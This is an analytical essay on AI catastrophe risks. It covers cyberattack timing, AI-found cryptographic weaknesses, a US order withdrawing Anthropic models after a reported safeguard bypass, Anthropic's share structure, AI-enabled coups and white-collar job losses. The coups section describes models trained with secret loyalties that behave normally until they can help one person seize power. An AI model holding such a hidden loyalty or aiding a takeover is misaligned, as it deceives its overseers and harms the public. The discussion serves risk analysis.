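One argument that AI favors defenders is that repairs last. Once Mozilla has removed a flaw from Firefox, every later attacker has to find another, and if AI finds flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, the supply shrinks. Unlike most attackers, defenders can also read the software's source code, test fixes before release and search for flaws without hiding. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher and persistent critic of Glasswing, nevertheless judged in July that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

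Machine-checked proofs go further than repairs because they show that a certain kind of failure cannot happen on any input within stated limits, whereas a test tries only some inputs. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws.

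Each proof covers only the property being proved. For one library, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. Proofs also do not protect against deception. In 2026, North Korean hackers posed as recruiters and persuaded employees of cryptocurrency companies to run harmful programs on their own machines. This attack would have worked even if the software on those machines had no flaws.

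The case for attackers is about timing. They can use an exploit the moment it works, while a defender has to wait for verification, a patch, testing and installation. For a flaw that becomes public when its patch comes out, a user's exposure is roughly:

days exposed = days until the user installs the patch − days until an attacker has a working exploit

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to test and install updates. If attackers need 40 days to write an exploit, the hospital is never exposed. If AI cuts that to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, although its staff are working as fast as before. If they then halve their time to 15 days, the hospital is still exposed for 13. Real attackers usually take longer than two days. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.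 But some attacks come much sooner than the median, and the PaperCut attackers took less than a week.

Defenders can save a great deal of work by installing the most urgent patches first. In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to prioritise flaws that attackers are already using and machines that face the internet. By October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed. But CISA adds a flaw to the list only after someone has been attacked through it.

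Both cases can be right, because they apply to different targets. Most people's browsers update themselves within days, and a browser's maker can pay for AI to search every line of its code. A hospital with old equipment, or a supermarket with a refrigeration controller that its maker no longer supports, faces faster attackers but doesn't get faster repairs. A long-run advantage for defenders is plausible, but the panel was asked about the years to 2030, and it isn't clear how much of that advantage will reach the organisations slowest to fix their software by then.

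### Early warning about broken encryption

Some flaws must be dealt with sooner than the usual 90 days. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves that a bank's website is genuine. An attacker who broke a widely used method could read private traffic or impersonate the bank. Mythos Preview had already found a smaller-scale example, a flaw in one encryption library that would have let an attacker forge a website's credentials.

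A maintainer could patch that library, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics is harder to fix because every program and device that uses the algorithm has to switch to another one. The companies therefore told the US government first, withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They did recommend switching to newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs.

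Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit. If the switch succeeds, the warning will have prevented a potentially enormous harm, but it will also have led to some expensive engineering and a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price.

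The warning worked because the people who found the weaknesses wanted to prevent the damage. Two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, and Google DeepMind had found weaknesses in an older form of RSA a month earlier, so others will probably make similar discoveries. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best public models. They may take longer to match the unreleased models used for these discoveries, but governments and large companies often take years to replace their cryptography. A spy agency may also have stored encrypted messages that it will be able to read later, and replacing the cryptography cannot protect those messages.

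### What $100 billion in losses would take

Over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year. The share of cybercrime losses that AI would have to cause is therefore:

share needed = $20 billion ÷ total yearly losses

The total is very uncertain, because many victims never report an attack and researchers disagree about which costs to include. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, so US losses were at least that high. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures forecast $10.5 trillion worldwide for 2025, which is hard to believe because it would be about 9% of world output. The three middle rows are round numbers chosen to span the range between these two figures.

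| Total yearly losses | Share AI would have to cause |
|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI, 2024) | Over 100%, so out of reach |
| $100 billion | 20% |
| $500 billion | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 2% |
| $10.5 trillion (Cybersecurity Ventures) | 0.2% |

If the true total is about $500 billion, AI would only have to increase it by 4% to reach the survey's threshold. Cheaper scams and break-ins could do that without any single disaster. On that assumption, the panel's 12% estimate looks low.

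A single event of that size would be unprecedented. NotPetya is usually cited as the costliest cyberattack. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world, shut down the shipping company Maersk and cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. The other figures below are also estimates, and some leave out part of the damage.

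| Incident | Estimated loss | Number needed for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 10 |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 (an accident) | $5.4 billion | 19 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | 25 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3 billion | 33 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | 40 |

None of these attacks depended on AI. The most expensive ones spread through something many organisations shared, such as a supplier's update or the same version of Windows. NotPetya and WannaCry both used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two to three months earlier, so the delay that made them possible was in the last step, installing the patch. AI could make such an attack worse by supplying several exploits at once, or by adapting to each network as it spread. But attackers who want money have little reason to cause destruction on this scale, and the campaigns of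 2026 stole data one victim at a time.

An attack on something everyone needs is probably the most likely way for a single event to cause $100 billion in damage. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the northeastern United States. It estimates the cost at $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. More than a decade later, nobody has carried out an attack like it.

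### What a million deaths would take

Cyberattacks have killed very few people so far. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to one patient's death. Other deaths have surely gone unrecorded, because it is hard to tell whether a delayed test or a diverted ambulance caused a death. Even several thousand unrecorded deaths would be far fewer than a million.

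To kill a million people, a cyberattack would have to deprive large populations of things they need to stay alive, for a long time. Stealing data or shutting down factories would not do that. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, many of them for days, in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths. A million deaths would be about 4,000 times as many, and would probably require a months-long blackout across several countries in which water supplies, hospitals and food distribution also failed and outside help could not arrive.

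In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. To keep a grid down for months, attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, in many places at once, and stop crews from repairing it. They would need knowledge of particular plants and their safety systems as well as skill with code.

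AI could supply some of that knowledge, and it could let a small group work on hundreds of plants in parallel. Attackers can already do physical damage through ordinary control equipment. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for sabotaging the refrigerators of some 700 supermarkets, though there is no sign that AI played a part. States are the most capable of attacking a power grid, but they have mostly held back for fear of retaliation, and a better AI model does not remove that fear. A better model matters more for a group that has nothing to lose but has so far lacked the skill. Spare transformers and switches that engineers can operate by hand would still help against such a group, even after every software defence had failed.

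## Concentration of power: who controls the strongest models

A model that finds thousands of software flaws gives whoever controls access to it an advantage over everyone else. A few companies control access to the strongest models, and in June 2026 the US government overruled one company's decision about who could use its model. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated an 11% chance of a catastrophe from power concentration, even with mitigation.

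### How the government withdrew two models

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department restricting access to Fable 5, its best public model, and Mythos 5, the version for selected organisations. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

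The trigger was a method, reportedly found by researchers at Amazon, of getting around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells competing models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

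More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

On 26 June the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

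### The legal tool

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing a rule that lists what it controls, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but the letter to Anthropic was much broader.

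| | Earlier practice | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Goods, software, source code and, briefly, model weights | The model itself |
| Remote use of a program | Not an export | An export |
| Who needs a licence to receive it | Usually particular buyers, uses or countries | Every foreign person, anywhere |

The second row has the most doubtful legal basis. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a possibly "strained fit", while Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible.

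An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. One department could therefore act within hours, while a court would probably have taken longer to rule than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

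### Voluntary testing, and licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to design classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that exceeds a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

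On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It also told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not want such requests to become permanent policy. The administration reportedly approved a wider release on 8 July.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. Developers can legally decline to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

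The label fits what happened, though a formal licence would concentrate less power in one respect, because applicants can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The administration completed its framework in August but kept it secret, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the list of covered models was unclear. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in law. Courts have much less to review when a company agrees to an informal request.

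Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a summary for investors, a federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. If the summary is correct, the courts did restrain the government, but it took about six months.

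### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its 26 October filing described five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale.

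| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
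| E | Employees who are not founders | Votes on a few issues |

The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they could elect directors who would, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast that 50.1%, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

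The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they cast:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3% of the votes

They own only about 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not affect the 50.1%, because the class F share has no economic value.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how founder control would end. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the class F share disappears. Before that process starts, control could narrow as founders leave, because two members would form a majority once only three were left. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

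The argument for this structure is that ordinary shareholders might push a company to release a profitable model before it is safe. Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions against their financial interests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the seven founders with Elon Musk, who alone controls SpaceX. But the founders have worked together for years and may seldom disagree, and outside investors cannot remove them if their judgement is poor. The trustees could restrain the founders through the board if they were willing to oppose the people the company most depends on.

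Votes are only one source of power over a company. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing, about 28 times its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate, although revenue is growing very fast. In the first half of the year, 48% of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. A supplier could seriously damage Anthropic without holding any votes, and in June a government department took away its best product in an afternoon.

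### Economies of scale

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million has to recover only $10. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on more computing power, which it also buys at lower prices. The extra computing power lets it train a better model, which attracts more customers.

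AI could strengthen this cycle by doing AI research. If a company's models made its research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would let it do 30 months' work at the old pace before a competitor reached the same point. Everyone else would have less time to respond to what the company did with its lead.

Competition has so far prevented a monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. An expensive model soon loses its value if a competitor matches it, so scale may bring high costs and low profits. Even a lasting monopoly would give a company power over its customers, which is much less than power over a country. Economies of scale would threaten democracy mainly if they made governments and armies depend on a single supplier for something they could not do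 without.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Every ruler has needed other people to carry out orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Yoon would not have needed the soldiers' cooperation if machines had done their work.

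*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state, a military commander or the leader of an AI company could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey one person. Someone with access to a developer's training process could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it could help the person it serves. A small group might also keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade while its opponents worked with weaker ones.

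Partly automating an army could be enough for a coup if the automation covered the right units. A coup requires control of a few places for a few days while everyone else waits to see who wins, which has never taken most of an army's soldiers. Armies are still made up of people, and replacing most soldiers by 2030 looks very unlikely. Automatic drones often miss their targets, and no country has robots that could hold a capital city against a hostile crowd.

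AI might also make coups harder. If a model were trained to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse, whereas a general can replace a reluctant soldier with a willing one. Opponents could also use AI to detect a plot or organise resistance. But the protection from refusals depends on who controls the training, and one company's refusal is a weak check while another company can do the same work. When Anthropic held to its limits on military use, the Pentagon turned to other companies, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

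### Losing influence without a coup

Power could also shift without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI comes to do people's work better and more cheaply, any company or country that keeps using people will fall behind. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove institutions' reasons to pay attention to the public.

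Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. A government that drew its revenue from a few AI companies would depend on those companies instead of on workers. Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers can pay for an army without taxing most of the population.

Norway is a good counterexample because it has a lot of oil and has stayed a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its institutions were strong enough to control the money. Retired people also count against the theory. They cannot strike and mostly pay little tax on wages, but governments protect their pensions because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI would still have votes too, and could use AI advisers to understand policies and organise.

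Kulveit and colleagues answer that the various forms of influence support each other. Votes matter because officials and soldiers enforce the result, and newspapers can criticise a government because readers or advertisers pay for them. If most of these supports weakened together, people might keep voting while their votes decided less and less. This is possible but hard to test, because nobody has specified how much lost influence would prove the theory right or wrong. The process would probably also take longer than the survey's five years.

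### Signs that can be measured

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, and governments and universities held most of the rest. The largest system, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance, and companies have installed much more capacity since.

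These shares show who could train a leading model and who would have to rent computers or ask permission, but not who uses the computing or for what purpose. Competing companies own the American 75%, so it becomes national power only if the government can direct them. The June order suggests that the government can at least stop them from serving customers.

Stock-market concentration is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of power. At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the index of large American companies known as the S&P 500, up from about 27% at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

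A fall of this size would reduce concentration only moderately. If the ten largest companies lost 25% and all the others lost 5%, the top ten's share would be:

(40 × 0.75) ÷ (40 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.95) = 30 ÷ 87 = 34%

That would still be well above the dot-com peak. But share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and a company keeps its computers and its influence with ministers when its price drops. Prices also don't show who makes the decisions. Four founders can decide most shareholder votes at Anthropic, although millions of people own it through funds and pensions.

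The small gap between open-weight and closed models is the most encouraging of these signs. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the leading models by Raschka's measure, so a company that withholds its best model does not keep others far behind for long. However, running many copies of such a large model requires a data centre, so few people can use it at the scale of a government or a large company. This comparison also covers only released models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones.

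### What would make it a catastrophe

On the survey's scale, an authoritarian takeover of one country is severe, and only a permanent regime or a worldwide collapse of democracy is catastrophic. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, and about half succeeded, so severe outcomes have many precedents. None of those coups led to a catastrophic outcome on the survey's scale.

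AI would therefore have to help a regime keep power as well as seize it. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, allies changed sides, mass protests broke out or a foreign army won. A regime with loyal AI systems would have less to fear from defections and protests. A system trained to continue a ruler's policies might also reduce the risk of a succession struggle. But rival states would still exist, and they would have AI too. For democracy to collapse worldwide, the takeover would probably have to happen in a country with a large lead in AI, and the new regime would have to use that lead against other states.

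Neither of the two 2026 cases comes close to this. The June order lasted less than three weeks, journalists reported on it, a customer sued, and the two sides negotiated an end to it. The cases matter because they show that a few people can decide who uses a leading model, with no public rule to guide them. A later government or set of founders could inherit the same power and want to do more with it.

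The 11% may be the least testable of the panel's five figures, because nobody will be able to confirm by 2030 that a regime is permanent. An expert who gives this outcome a probability must be judging how hard a new regime would be to remove, and experts with the same facts can differ greatly on that.

### What could reduce the risk

Safeguards that screen requests help little against concentration of power, because a government that replaces its officials with AI, or a company that uses AI to outgrow its competitors, mostly needs it for ordinary work such as drafting letters, analysing records and writing software. The people who might abuse their power may also control the safeguards. A developer can remove the safeguards from an internal version of its model, and a government can demand a version without them.

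Competition law acts on ownership. Regulators can block a merger between developers, stop a cloud company from favouring its own models, or require a dominant company to deal fairly with competitors. This takes a long time. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025, nearly five years later, which is about as long as the survey's period. Breaking up a leading developer might also intensify the race between developers, which the panel considered dangerous in itself.

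Checks on government could work faster. Conner's Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of serious harm before any shutdown, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. It also calls for access to the courts and a way for Congress to overturn an order. The 30-day limit would not have affected the June order, which ended after 19 days, but the requirement for a written finding would have made officials explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models they left alone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models but wants a "transparent, fair, clear" process in law.

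The state safety laws and the White House accord mostly deal with companies' safety procedures. An auditor who checks a developer's safeguards could also search its models for secret loyalties, but only if the rules require it and the developer gives the auditor access to the training process. Davidson and colleagues propose such audits, along with rules that forbid models from helping anyone seize power.

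They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. If a president's staff can use a model to draft emergency powers, then legislators, judges and inspectors should be able to use an equally good one to examine the draft. This would prevent one branch of government from gaining an advantage just because the others had weaker tools, though it would not prevent a takeover by force. Developers could similarly require several people to approve any change to a model's aims, so that no single executive could alter them in secret.

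### The conflict with weapons policy

Biosecurity experts expected that safeguards, including a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed, would remove most of the epidemic risk added by AI. That requirement would also let a few companies, and the governments that can pressure them, decide who uses the models.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Developer can close accounts and improve safeguards | Developer decides who has access |
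| Government approval before release | Can stop a dangerous model early | Officials gain leverage over developers |
| Access for selected partners only | Fewer possible attackers | Partners gain an advantage over outsiders |
| Published weights | Nobody can recall copies or maintain safeguards | Nobody can switch off users' copies |
| DNA screening and faster software repairs | Help whichever model an attacker uses | Little effect |

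Publishing weights spreads the ability to do harm more evenly than it spreads power. One copy of a model may be enough for a small group that wants to make a pathogen, but a political party or newspaper that wants to keep up with a government needs enough computers to run many copies. This is a reason to keep the models most useful for biological weapons closed. It is a weaker reason to close all models, because published models limit what closed developers can charge, and products built on a downloaded model would have kept working on 12 June.

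Screening DNA orders and repairing software largely avoid the conflict, an advantage that estimates of misuse alone leave out. Where governments do restrict a model, they could let many organisations qualify for access under published criteria, with a right of appeal, instead of through private talks with officials. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

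Restrictions should also have an end date. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, attackers can use it instead, and the restriction mainly keeps out people who obey the rules.

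## Unemployment and inequality: the missing white-collar jobs in the United States

Saeri and colleagues' panel also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of leading to a catastrophe, even with mitigation. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on the damage so far. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report's main finding is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The jobs are missing only relative to that projection, so nobody can list the people affected.

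### Where the 1.5 million comes from

The researchers took the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019, extended it to 2026 and subtracted the actual number of jobs:

missing jobs = 33.4 million on the old path − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. So a little under half of the missing white-collar jobs were lost, and the rest would have been created if growth had continued.

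The size of the gap depends on the years used for the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a gap of 2.3 million, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. That calculation may cover a different set of industries, but starting the trend in 2010 instead of 2005 would by itself tend to make the gap larger, because it leaves out the deep recession of 2008 and 2009 and includes only the recovery.

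An earlier estimate put the whole economy more than five million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* argues that this trend is a poor guide to normal growth, because falling unemployment had pushed up job growth during the recovery before the pandemic, and unemployment can't keep falling forever.

Immigration has also dropped and the baby boomers are retiring, so some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). If the normal growth of white-collar employment had slowed by 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019, the gap would be about 1.1 million jobs, and a slowdown of 0.7 points a year would remove it.

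### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

A company with 1,000 employees may lose 100 a year to retirement and resignation. If it hires 90 replacements, it shrinks by 1% without dismissing anyone. The report's researchers think something like this has happened across white-collar work.

National figures fit that account. Layoffs are low, and unemployment was 4% in November. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives the bank's count of job cuts that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Even if all these cuts took place and affected white-collar workers, they would explain only about a seventh of the gap. Some employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The bank estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, though few of those are likely to go to former office workers.

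The report's evidence that AI is involved comes from job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the wider economy, that share hardly changed.

But technology companies, which use AI heavily, also hired too many people during the pandemic. Quartz (2026) reports that the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted this, and that white-collar job postings fell 35.8% between early 2023 and early 2025. Higher interest rates discouraged hiring over the same period. The researchers therefore name AI only as a possible cause. The main argument against over-hiring as a full explanation is that the decline has lasted more than three years, a long time for a correction.

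### Young workers in the payroll records

To isolate AI's effect, economists need to compare workers who are similar except in how much of their work AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

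Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable shortfall. It arose because employers hired fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

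Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used firms with records going back to 2018 to compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for several rival explanations.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
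| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the result. A 2022 tax change also seems to explain little of it. The change raised the short-term cost of developing software because companies could no longer deduct that spending immediately, but leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

Adjusting for education matters much more, and there are two possible explanations. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which has nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. After all three adjustments, chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference.

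Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points, which reversed the boom and left relative employment about 17 points below its earlier level.

A bigger worry is that ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms, may not represent the country. The American Community Survey, a national household survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the national effect may be much smaller than 19%.

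Monthly updates since then show slow growth in exposed jobs. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July, employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in the most exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed. ADP's November update suggests that slightly older workers may now be affected. EuroZprávy.cz's *Nahradí AI lidské zaměstnance?* reports that employment of people aged 26 to 30 in exposed jobs had fallen 3.4% in a year.

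### Four studies with other comparisons

ADP's records show people's occupations but not whether their employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, filled that gap by asking Danish workers about chatbots and linking the answers to official pay records. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, examined American claims for unemployment benefits. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026. The credit insurer Coface tracked French job vacancies, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026).

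| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result | Main rival explanation or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, 11 exposed occupations | Chatbot users and non-users; employers that do and don't encourage use | No effect on pay or hours; average effects above 2% ruled out | Ends in December 2024 |
| Frank and colleagues | State benefit records, 2015 to October 2025 | More and less exposed occupations | Unemployment risk rose from early 2022, before ChatGPT | Interest rates |
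| Fairlie and Wu | National household survey | Older graduates; young people without degrees | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment | Misses graduates who took worse jobs |
| Coface | Vacancies registered with the French job agency | More and less exposed jobs in the same sector | 12.4% lower growth for each 10 points of exposure | Design can't separate AI from other causes |

The Danish study is the strongest evidence against the idea that chatbots had replaced junior staff by 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others. This comparison could miss an effect that reached both groups, for example if employers without chatbots stopped hiring because they expected to automate later. The study also ends before AI agents could finish a day's programming on their own. A later study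 found no significant effect on young workers in Norway either, although 35% of workers there used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026).

Frank and colleagues found that once they adjusted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explained almost none of the change in unemployment risk. This result and the payroll study's could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. People usually have to lose a job before they can claim unemployment benefits, so a graduate whom nobody hires does not appear in the claims data. Interest rates could have driven layoffs while something else reduced hiring.

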